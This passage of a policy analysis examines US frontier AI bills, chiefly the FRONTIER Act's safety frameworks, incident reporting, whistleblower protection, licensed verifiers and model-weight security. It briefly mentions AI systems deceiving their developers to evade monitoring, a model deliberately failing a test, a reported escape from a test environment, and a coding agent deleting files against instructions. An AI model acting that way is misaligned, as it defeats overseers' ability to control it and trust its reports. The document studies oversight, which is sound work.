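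The text partly supports both readings. Section 4 lists only information that a framework must include, which favors the narrow reading. But the bill defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and a threshold that no model will reach does not mitigate anything. A developer that disliked a strict rule could sue, and a judge would decide the question without giving the Under Secretary's view any special weight, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on unclear statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Congress could avoid the lawsuit by adding a sentence that lets the Under Secretary set minimum thresholds.

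The criticism is therefore fair to the bill as written, but it applies much more to middle-tier developers than to larger ones. A company as large as Alder would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework is adequate. A middle-tier developer, which might spend $9 billion on AI in three years, would need only an auditor to check that it followed its own framework. For that tier, the minimum requirements are the only legal protection against a weak framework, and a future administration could make them weak.

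Publication would add some pressure, because journalists, customers and rival companies would notice if Alder's threshold was five times as high as everyone else's. But they would have less to compare it with if all the developers loosened their frameworks at about the same time, which could easily happen in a close race.

### Reports at release

Every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier, would have to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report would give the release date, the intended uses and restrictions, the languages and types of output, and a way to contact the developer. It would also give the results of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and say how far third parties took part in them. A developer could publish the report and release the model at the same time, which would leave outsiders no chance to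 object first.

The bill would not require risk results from some developers whose results might matter most. A report must include a risk assessment only if the developer carried it out under its framework, and a developer in the lowest tier does not need a framework. Birch, the invented company with little revenue and $12 billion of spending, could comply by listing its model's languages and intended uses, without assessing whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The bill would be better if it required a basic risk assessment from every frontier developer.

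A developer would not have to publish a report if it gave outsiders a model mainly so that they could evaluate it, because this would not count as deployment. It could also postpone publication if it deployed a model confidentially for security reasons, such as to let electric utilities look for flaws in their software, but it would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time it gave access.

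The bill bans knowingly false or misleading statements in release reports, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Alder would not break the ban by reporting a low score if its model had deliberately failed the test and Alder had no reason to suspect this. The ban does not cover frameworks, incident reports or reports on internal use. This omission matters less because lying to a federal agency is already a crime, and a false description in a framework would usually also be a failure to follow that framework.

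Developers could redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their "risk-prevention mechanisms", or to comply with other laws. They would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for five years and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. The phrase "risk-prevention mechanisms" is worryingly broad, since a safety framework consists almost entirely of them. Some secrecy is necessary, because a list of requests that a filter misses would help an attacker. But section 4 provides no procedure for challenging an excessive redaction. The Under Secretary may set standards for the justifications, and would need to do so for the public to learn much from these documents.

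### Internal use and registration

Large developers would send the Under Secretary confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. A developer could propose a different schedule, subject to the Under Secretary's agreement. The bill requires only a summary of the developer's own assessment, so officials could receive a reassuring summary without seeing the test results behind it.

Large developers would also have to register. They could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless they had a current disclosure statement and had paid a fee. This requirement would apply from one year after enactment or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A privately held developer would name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company would name only owners of 50 percent or more, so most public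 companies would not name any owners. The statement would also list the company's names, offices and contact people, and the developer would renew it every year or when the information changes materially.

This resembles a license, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a developer for being unsafe. The government would mainly use the statement to learn who controls each company and whom to call in an emergency. Operating without a statement would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for a company that spends billions on AI.

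### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The bill requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, which it defines as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- people lose control of a frontier model
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

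Only the second kind requires harm. The fourth excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, since otherwise developers would have to file a report whenever such a test provoked deception.

The bill does not define loss of control, and people could reasonably disagree about what the term covers. The July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment would almost certainly qualify, because this category has no exception for tests. A coding agent that deletes a customer's files against instructions is a less clear case. A cautious company might report hundreds of minor mishaps while a less cautious one reported none, and the second company would look safer. The Under Secretary would need to define the term early.

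In the sponsors' statements on Capitol Releases, Representative Houchin cited the July escape as an incident that should not stay hidden. Under the bill, the public might still not have learned of it, because developers would report confidentially and the Under Secretary would give Congress and the president only anonymized, combined information about incidents once a year, starting by January 2028. Section 4 also doesn't require a developer to warn the victim, so Hugging Face would have had to find the intruder itself or rely on OpenAI to tell it voluntarily.

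A separate House bill, introduced on 25 June 2026, would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Such reports could reach the government before anything goes wrong.

### A theft, hour by hour

A developer would have to report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

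At 2 a.m. on a Friday, an alarm at Alder shows an unusual amount of data leaving one of its servers. This might be a thief or a badly configured backup, so Alder investigates. At 3 p.m. on Sunday, its engineers find that an outsider has copied part of a frontier model's weights. Alder now has its reasonable belief, and its report is due at 3 p.m. on Wednesday. (A strict official might argue that the alarm was enough and the report was due at 2 a.m. on Monday, which is a good reason for Alder to report early.)

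The bill requires the first report to include only the date, the reason the event is a critical safety incident, whether it involved internal use, and anything the Under Secretary adds by regulation. Alder can amend the report when it learns how much the thief took.

At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, Alder finds messages showing that the thief has a complete copy and plans to use it to attack a hospital's computers that night. Alder is legally required to tell law enforcement by 10 a.m. on Wednesday, but the attack could happen before then, so Alder should call at once.

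The 72-hour rule applies "except as provided in" the paragraph on imminent risk. Read literally, this could mean that Alder reports the most dangerous incidents to the police instead of to Commerce. The sponsors probably wanted both reports and could make that clear by changing a few words.

Section 4 gives the Under Secretary no power to demand Alder's server logs or question its engineers. The Under Secretary could ask for more information in the report, but only through a general regulation. For a company of Alder's size, the Under Secretary could also order a new assessment by an outside verifier. If the thief had robbed Birch instead, the office would depend much more on what Birch chose to tell it.

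### How the reporting rules changed

Section 111 of the June draft followed the same basic plan, requiring frameworks from large developers, and release reports and incident reports from all frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum found that its requirements closely followed existing state laws. The section would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill tightened several of the rules but dropped the draft's protection for employees.

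| | June 2026 draft | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards for frameworks | Commerce may set them | Commerce must set them within 180 days |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is at risk | 24 hours | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
| Model deceives its developer | Not an incident | An incident if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
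| Registration | None | Yearly, for large developers |
| Protection for employees who report violations | Yes | No |

Under the June deadline, Commerce might have learned of the theft from Alder 12 days later than under the July bill. By then the thief could have sold copies to several buyers.

Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on 19 November, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The revision still treats deception of the developer as a reportable incident, and it adds near misses and incidents the developer should have known about.

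The last of these, a "should have known" rule, covers companies that fail to monitor for incidents. Under the July bill, the 72 hours start when a developer learns the relevant facts. If Alder's alarm had gone to an inbox that nobody read for two months, Alder could argue that the 72 hours had not started, and a company with poor monitoring would have fewer incidents to report than a careful one. The rule removes this advantage, though officials would have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable.

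Reports of near misses would help an agency learn faster, because disasters are rare. If an intruder got into Alder's network but Alder cut the connection before the intruder reached the weights, the July bill would not require a report, even though the same technique might work at another company the following week. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, partly because pilots who promptly report their own mistakes can often avoid a penalty. AI developers may be less willing to share details if a report mainly gives the government evidence against them. The new office could also receive far more reports than its staff could read, so it would need a fairly narrow definition of a near miss.

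### Employees who report dangers

All these duties depend on the developer reporting honestly. An employee who sees the company hide an incident may be the only other source, and employees have had good reasons to stay quiet. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter objecting to broad confidentiality agreements. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers they worried about were legal.

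The AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025, H.R. 3460, would prohibit retaliation against workers who report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. Representative Jay Obernolte (R-California) sponsored it in the House, and Senator Chuck Grassley (R-Iowa) led the Senate version.

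DLA Piper lists the act among the bills that the June draft incorporated. According to the firm, section 113 of the draft protects employees and independent contractors but defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law or regulations. That definition is narrower than the 2025 act's, and it might not have helped the people who signed the 2024 letter.

A duty to follow a published framework would make even this narrow protection more useful. If Alder promised in its framework to block 99 percent of dangerous requests and secretly released a model that blocked 97 percent, it would be breaking federal law, and section 113 would protect an engineer who reported it. Without that promise, the engineer might have no protection. A weak framework would therefore limit what employees can safely report and what the government can enforce.

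The July bill lets any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, so a developer's employees could do so too. But the Under Secretary must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. An engineer's report that contradicted Alder's could go unread, and the bill would not stop Alder from firing the engineer for sending it. Congress could fix both problems by restoring section 113, with the 2025 act's broader definition, and requiring the office to read reports from a developer's staff.

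Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. The federal whistleblower law for airline workers makes such cases easier to bring. A worker has to show only that their report contributed to the firing, and the employer must then present clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the worker anyway.

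## Audits and independent verifiers

Outside reviewers can find a hidden safety failure without an employee having to risk their job to report it. The FRONTIER Act requires two kinds of outside review. A compliance auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, assesses whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough.

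If Alder set its nerve agent threshold at the lax 50 percent described earlier and released its new model without special safeguards, a compliance auditor would have to report that Alder had kept its promises, but an IVO could report that the threshold is far too high.

### The compliance audit

Every large developer would hire an auditor once a year. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence", including experience working with people who know how to make frontier models safe, but would not need a license. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the fee depend on the result.

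The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material deviations, and assess internal controls, such as whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor could see unredacted records and question staff, but the developer could restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on site. Those limits are reasonable for model weights but less so for test results, because an auditor who has to compare hundreds of results from memory will miss things.

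The June 2026 draft would have required every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have one IVO check both its compliance and the adequacy of its framework, according to the sponsors' summary quoted in Cybersecurity Dive. The July bill requires an IVO only for very large developers, which must also have the ordinary audit. A company with $1 billion in annual revenue would have needed an IVO under the draft, but under the bill it would need only an auditor, however much it spent on AI.

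### Getting and losing a license

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and metrics, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the bill's safety standard. The Under Secretary might struggle to make the second finding in good faith, because an IVO can only recommend improvements and developers might not make them.

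The bill sets no deadline for the first license, and the duty to hire an IVO begins a year after that license is issued. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027 and the first license came on 1 April 2028, Alder would have until 1 April 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until October 2029. An Under Secretary who disliked the system could keep it from starting by issuing no licenses. Congress could prevent this by setting a date after which government staff would do the assessments if no IVO was available.

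The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license after finding any of the following:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work
- it is no longer independent of the AI industry
- new technology has made its methods obsolete
- it has failed to meet its obligations under section 5
- models it verified do not meet the safety standard

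An IVO has a defense to the last of these if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives it a good reason to put its concerns in writing, but may also lead to long, defensive reports in which the important recommendation is hard to find.

Mandatory revocation could make officials reluctant to find fault with an IVO. The bill's literal text would require the Under Secretary to revoke a license over a report that was one day late. If there were only two licensed IVOs, revoking one's license would leave every developer dependent on the other. The accounting profession has had this problem since 2002, when the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, left only four big firms. A power to fine or suspend an IVO would be easier to use.

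### From report to response

A very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access, on request, to the unredacted records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the assessment. The developer's security rules would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, a stricter requirement than the one for compliance audits. In its report, the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access.

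The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least every six months. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to repeat a finding or to check on a correction. If Alder's IVO submits a report on 1 March, the deadlines are as follows:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March (day 0) | The IVO sends its report to Alder and the Under Secretary simultaneously |
| 15 March (day 14) | Alder tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections |
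| 22 March (day 21) | The IVO gives Alder a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 31 March (day 30) | Alder sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report |

Simultaneous delivery makes it harder for Alder to get an official finding softened before the government reads it. But the bill does not stop the IVO from showing Alder a draft first, and the two would probably discuss it. Banning this would leave more factual errors in the reports, so requiring the IVO to keep each draft for the Under Secretary might be better.

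The IVO would also have to file a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, that its recommended corrections are no longer enough, or that something Alder told the government is no longer accurate. Alder would then have seven days to reply, and the Under Secretary would receive the reply and the IVO's opinion on it by day 21. If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

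None of these steps has to happen before a release. In the Washington Examiner, Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who helped develop the IVO model, compared verification under the June draft to a crash test of the product. The July bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. The IVO would probably test models as part of that review, but Alder could release a model in April and replace it in August without a full report in between.

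The public would see less than the government. A developer could redact trade secrets and its "risk-prevention mechanisms", as it could in its framework, and the Freedom of Information Act would not apply to the government's copies. Federal and participating state officials could challenge a redaction as excessive, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the Under Secretary agrees.

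### Benefits against catastrophe

IVOs would judge developers by whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill's definition, a developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The natural reading is a comparison of expected values:

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × loss if it happens

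If Alder expects $40 billion in benefits from a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 5 percent, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. The IVO would have to choose between 1 and 5 percent without any record of similar catastrophes, so two competent IVOs could easily disagree.

The benefits are also uncertain because the bill does not specify whose benefits count, over what period, or against what baseline. If Alder's existing model already provides $37 billion of the $40 billion, the new one adds only $3 billion. Alder would pass at 1 percent if the IVO counted all the benefits and fail if it counted only the increase. Counting only the increase makes more sense, because customers could keep using the old model, but the bill's wording better fits counting all the benefits.

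A developer could also pass while ignoring a cheap precaution. Suppose a $2 million filter would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, reducing the expected loss by $5 billion. Alder already passes without the filter, so the standard does not require it. Negligence law handles this case better. Under a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Congress could require both that the benefits outweigh the risk and that the developer take every such precaution.

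The more useful a model is, the more danger the standard allows. A model that brought $2 trillion in medical benefits would pass even if a trillion-dollar disaster were certain. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but a patient usually gets the benefit of a drug along with its risk and can refuse to take it. People who die in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

The standard can still be defended. A rule that allowed no catastrophic risk could keep every highly capable model off the market, including models that help people defend against attacks. A fixed limit, such as a one-in-a-million chance, would be useless if nobody could measure the chance that accurately. The Under Secretary, who has the power to set minimum requirements for assessments, could make the weighing more disciplined by requiring each IVO to give its estimates of benefits and risks, with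 ranges. Officials could then see when a favorable finding depended on an optimistic guess.

The bill also leaves open who makes the final decision on what risk is acceptable. According to Hadfield, the June draft would have had CAISI set the level of acceptable risk, working with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. The July bill sets a general test in the statute, which each IVO applies through its approved plan. Since a developer chooses its own IVO, it could look for one whose plan allows a generous assessment of benefits.

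### Ignoring the verifier

Suppose the IVO recommends that Alder lower its nerve agent threshold from 50 percent to 10 percent, and Alder replies on time that it will only study the question. The IVO then gives its opinion that this response is inadequate. If Alder sends that opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes the redacted report, it has probably complied with section 5.

Under the July text, a very large developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for listed violations, including failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, failing to answer its report and misrepresenting something material in the post-assessment report. Failing to make a recommended correction is not listed, and section 5 never directly requires a developer to meet the safety standard. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, but only to make the developer comply with section 5.

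If Alder promised a correction and did not make it, the IVO would have to file a supplemental report once it found that Alder's statement was no longer accurate, and Alder would have to respond again. The bill does not require Alder to publish these exchanges, but the IVO's next regular report would have to identify any remaining weakness, and Alder would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of that report. These published documents could matter to customers and insurers, and might matter a great deal in a lawsuit after an accident. The government could use an emergency order if the risk became imminent, but until then Alder could keep selling a model that its IVO considered inadequately protected.

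Charlie Bullock of LawAI had noticed the same weakness in the June draft, warning in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to do anything meaningful about the auditor's advice. Trahan's office had signaled it might fix the problem, but the July bill left it in place. Hadfield had read the draft differently and wrote that a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block deployment if an IVO found a product too dangerous.

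The Under Secretary might try to fill the gap by regulation. Section 3 calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which could conceivably cover corrections by developers. But the phrase is in a list of rules about IVOs, so it more likely means corrections by an IVO at risk of losing its license. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as narrow. Bullock, who would prefer Congress to write a clear enforcement provision, points out that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into statutes.

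If Congress made every IVO recommendation binding, it would invite a legal challenge. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest, partly because it gave private companies power over others in their industry. The comparison is imperfect because IVOs would be independent of the developers they assess. Still, it would be safer to let the Under Secretary review a disputed recommendation and order the developer to comply. This review would also protect developers from bad recommendations that an IVO made to keep its license.

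### Too few verifiers

The Institute for Security and Technology found that very few outsiders are qualified to audit frontier AI. It was criticizing OpenAI's blueprint, but the objection applies equally to the FRONTIER Act. Hadfield largely agrees, and says that a few small organizations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, do the strongest independent work and depend on whatever access they can negotiate with developers.

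Hadfield draws the opposite conclusion from the shortage, arguing that if the law guarantees verifiers customers and access, investors will fund them and skilled people will join them. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes to set up IVOs. This is plausible because the cost would be small for developers. Employing 40 specialists at $500,000 each would cost an IVO $20 million a year, about 0.3 percent of Alder's annual spending on AI development.

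Money would not solve the problem immediately. Many of the best candidates have worked for AI companies and own shares in them, while the bill requires IVOs to be independent of the industry. Applying that requirement strictly would exclude much of the available talent, but a loose rule would let people assess companies in which they own shares. Requiring staff to sell their shares and wait a year or two before assessing a former employer would be a reasonable compromise, though IVOs would take longer to start work.

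The bill would help somewhat by letting an IVO subcontract specialized work while remaining responsible for it. A larger firm could assess Alder's governance and hire a small laboratory to test whether the model helps with pathogens. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they have enough capacity, and how independent they are. Its first report would be due a year after enactment, probably before any developer had to hire an IVO.

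### Who pays, and who can sue

Illinois also has an audit law for frontier developers, and Bullock expects it to lead to a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause the least trouble for the companies that choose and pay them. An IVO under the July bill would face even more pressure in one respect, because so few companies could hire it. If five developers were in the top tier, losing one would mean losing a fifth of the possible market.

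King argues that competition would improve verifiers' work, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier. But a developer mostly benefits from speed, low prices and a favorable report, while the public benefits from strictness. An IVO's strictness would depend on the threat of losing its license, as King also recognizes. That threat works only if the government can tell a careful favorable report from a careless one.

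Bullock thinks federal rules on conflicts of interest and audit quality could prevent the race to the bottom, and the July bill requires such rules. But the bill's ban on fees that depend on results appears only in the section on compliance audits, so the Under Secretary would have to extend it to IVOs by regulation. Section 5 also doesn't limit how often a developer can change its IVO. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer select them.

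The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, except for a federal lawsuit over death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The victim would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO intentionally acted for a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk that made harm highly probable. An IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

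If an IVO knowingly approved useless safeguards and a cyberattack then destroyed $5 billion of property without injuring anyone, the property owners could not sue the IVO, but the government could still revoke its license. Compliance auditors and the developer would not have this immunity.

Without some protection from liability, few organizations would want to be IVOs. A firm with $20 million in revenue could not survive a $5 billion judgment, and insurers might refuse to cover it. But the bill gives IVOs more protection than they need. Congress could instead cap what a careless IVO has to pay and require it to carry insurance up to that amount, which would give the insurer a reason to check the IVO's work. The cap should not apply to an IVO that lies.

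### Government testers

The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that private verification is necessary. The government usually licenses private assessors when it has too much work to do alone, as in FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. There are only about five frontier developers, so the institute thinks government assessors could start sooner and stay independent more easily. They would also have easier access to the classified information needed for some weapons tests. The institute accepts that the workload could grow as developers produce more versions and use more models internally, and thinks it would be reasonable to use both public and private assessors.

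A government team would still have to compete with AI companies for the same specialists while paying government salaries. King prefers to leave technical judgments to private experts because they can change their methods without waiting for a new law. King thinks Congress should fund CAISI generously to develop tests that everyone can use, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. The foundation where King works had attacked the compulsory government testing program in Senator Blackburn's draft, so private verifiers seem to appeal to some people who would oppose government ones. Fathom, which developed the IVO model with Hadfield, also welcomed the FRONTIER Act.

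An IVO can change its tests quickly only if its license allows it, which weakens the speed argument. Under the July bill, the IVO must follow the plan that the Under Secretary approved. That plan must explain how the methods will keep up with new technology, so a well-written plan could allow routine updates. If it doesn't, the IVO would have to choose between using an outdated test and risking its license.

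On balance, a mix of government and private testing seems best. Government specialists could test for nuclear and other classified weapons risks, and private verifiers could test for the rest. The government could also secretly repeat a sample of the private tests to check whether a verifier was being careless, without duplicating all its work.

### When the government chooses the evaluator

Trahan's November revision directly addresses the conflict of interest by having the government assign evaluators to developers and guarantee the evaluators access. An evaluator that gave Alder a bad report would then have no reason to fear that Alder would replace it with a friendlier one.

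There is good evidence that changes like this can work. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

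Because the economists changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. A smoke reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgment about catastrophic risk. Still, the experiment supports combining assignment with independent payment and repeat tests. If Alder still paid the evaluator directly, it could pressure the evaluator by disputing invoices or offering other work.

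If the government assigns evaluators, an administration friendly with Alder could give it a lenient one, or send a harsh one to a company it disliked. Random assignment among qualified evaluators would prevent most of this, though with only two or three available, the draw would offer little variety. Government assignment would also make evaluators compete to impress the government instead of the developers. That is an improvement if officials value accuracy, but evaluators would have less reason to work quickly or charge less.

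Guaranteed access is a smaller change, since the July bill already gives IVOs a broad right to records, staff and systems. Its value would depend partly on timing, because an evaluator who can request a model only after Alder finishes it will learn less than one who can test it throughout training. Access to a version without safeguards also matters, since someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals.

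Under the MONITOR Act, private verifiers' assessments would feed into a licensing decision. The regulator could refuse to approve Alder's next model until Alder made a recommended correction, so Alder could not ignore recommendations for new releases. But a mistaken assessment would also do more harm. Alder might lose months of sales, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would let it publish its disagreement and carry on. Developers under MONITOR would therefore need a quick way to get a second assessment.

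## Security of model weights, chips and data centers

Licenses, audits and safety frameworks bind the developer, so they do little to constrain someone who steals a model's weights. Suppose a spy copies the weights of Alder's newest model. Even if Alder had passed every test in every bill, the spy would not seek approval, hire a verifier or report incidents. A government order for Alder to shut the model down would not stop the spy's copy. As with published weights, no filters or account bans would apply to the copy, and the spy could remove its refusals.

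Stealing a model is also much cheaper than training one. A training run at the compute threshold costs roughly $140 million, but a spy with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. The spy could then run it on about 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

A stolen model loses value as other developers catch up. If the AI Futures Project is right that the American lead over China is roughly four to eight months, a Chinese laboratory would gain about that much time by stealing the best American model. A criminal group that could never train such a model would gain more, at least until somebody openly released an equally good one.

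A law can make model weights harder to steal, or it can track and restrict the hardware needed to train and run models. The Romney bill has detailed provisions for both.

### Security standards for developers

Under Section 7 of the Senate text of the Romney bill, the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, would "develop or identify" standards for safeguarding model weights and other sensitive information. The director would coordinate with the National Security Agency, NIST and the bill's new Under Secretary. CISA could therefore adopt existing standards, and the bill suggests drawing on the bulletins that security agencies publish jointly. Developers would have to implement the standards and report on how they had done so. The new office could set up ways to verify those reports, but would not have to.

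A standard could cap how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. If Alder limited this to 10 megabits per second, copying one terabyte would take more than nine days, which would give Alder a much better chance of noticing a theft. A strict cap would also slow Alder's own work, because researchers would have to wait when they move weights between sites.

The section sets no deadline for the standards, although the bill gives the Under Secretary a year to write most of the other rules. The standards may also miss the models most worth stealing, because the bill covers only models that users in the United States can access. A finished model that Alder has not yet released might therefore be exempt. A startup that fine-tunes a large open-weight model, however, counts as a developer. Unless CISA wrote an exception, the startup might have to guard weights that anyone can download.

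The FRONTIER Act avoids that last problem by referring only to "nonpublic" weights. A large developer would explain in its safety framework how it protects them from unauthorized modification or transfer. The Commerce Department's minimum requirements for frameworks would have to cover this protection, though it is unclear how strict they could be. Birch, the invented company with too little revenue to need a framework, would have to report a theft, but section 4 would not require it to take precautions against one.

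For the largest developers, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from how a company stores a model. An independent verification organization could therefore find Alder's precautions inadequate because its weights were too easy to steal. But every outsider with access to Alder's systems is another person a spy could bribe or impersonate. The bill lets developers impose security rules on compliance auditors for reasons of cybersecurity and national security, but for verifiers it mentions only trade secrets and confidential business information. Weights are almost certainly trade secrets, so the difference may not matter much, but Congress could easily apply the longer list of reasons to both auditors and verifiers.

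The June 2026 draft was more tentative. It called for studies on the security of weights and data centers, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. It would also have extended through 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without worrying about antitrust law. Such sharing would help if the same intruder tried several laboratories in turn. Under the draft, CAISI would have written guidelines on threats such as model tampering, but the summary from Representative Trahan's office describes them as voluntary.

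The case for binding federal standards is stronger for weight security than for most other parts of a framework. People have been securing valuable computer files for decades, whereas nobody has much experience measuring whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The National Security Agency also knows more than any AI company about how foreign intelligence services break into networks.

Public descriptions of the SAFE and MONITOR Acts focus on testing models and blocking dangerous releases, neither of which would prevent theft. The evaluators SAFE would place inside companies might notice poor security, and the government could perhaps include security in its standards. SAFE would also give CAISI a reason to track computing power, because a limit on the inputs to AI development works only if someone can measure those inputs.

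### Reporting large data centers

Under the Romney bill, the owner of a "covered data center" would have to report their name and the center's location to the Under Secretary. A covered data center is a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. President Biden used the same figure in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

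Chips never reach their theoretical maximum during training, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Utilization is the share of the maximum that they achieve. At a utilization of 40 percent, a data center exactly at the threshold would reach 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

The table assumes that each chip can do at most 10^15 operations per second.

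| Chips in one place | Maximum operations per second | Time to reach 10^26 at 40 percent | Owner must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2 × 10^19 | 145 days | No |
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 29 days | Yes |
| 500,000 | 5 × 10^20 | 6 days | Yes |

The smallest of these data centers could train a frontier model in under five months, and the government would not know it existed. Five such data centers in different towns could also share a training run and finish in about a month if the links between them were fast enough. A threshold of 10^19 would work better, since a single site below it would need more than nine months. The government would receive more reports, but each owner would only have to give a name and an address.

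The bill doesn't specify how precise the operations must be. A chip that does 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers might do four times as many with less precise 4-bit numbers. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests using the higher figure, so 25,000 of these chips would reach the threshold instead of 100,000. The definition also refers to "training" frontier models, so the owner of a data center that only runs finished models might argue that the data center is exempt, even though its chips could start training one the next day.

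These reports would give officials a list of places where someone could train a frontier model quickly. They would not include the number of chips, the customers or the work in progress. They also would not help officials find a stolen model, which needs only 16 chips to run.

### Identity checks on foreign buyers

The Romney bill would require the Under Secretary to issue "know-your-customer" standards within a year. Banks follow similar rules to catch money launderers. The standards would apply to sellers of advanced chips and to infrastructure-as-a-service providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, whenever they deal with a foreign person. The seller would have to collect at least:

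- the customer's name
- the customer's internet protocol (IP) address, if there is one
- the location where the customer will use the product
- information on who ultimately owns or benefits from the customer

Sellers would also have to keep this information, protect customers' private data, and identify and report customers or transactions that could threaten national security. The bill does not expressly require a seller to refuse a suspicious order or wait for the government's answer, although existing export law might forbid the sale.

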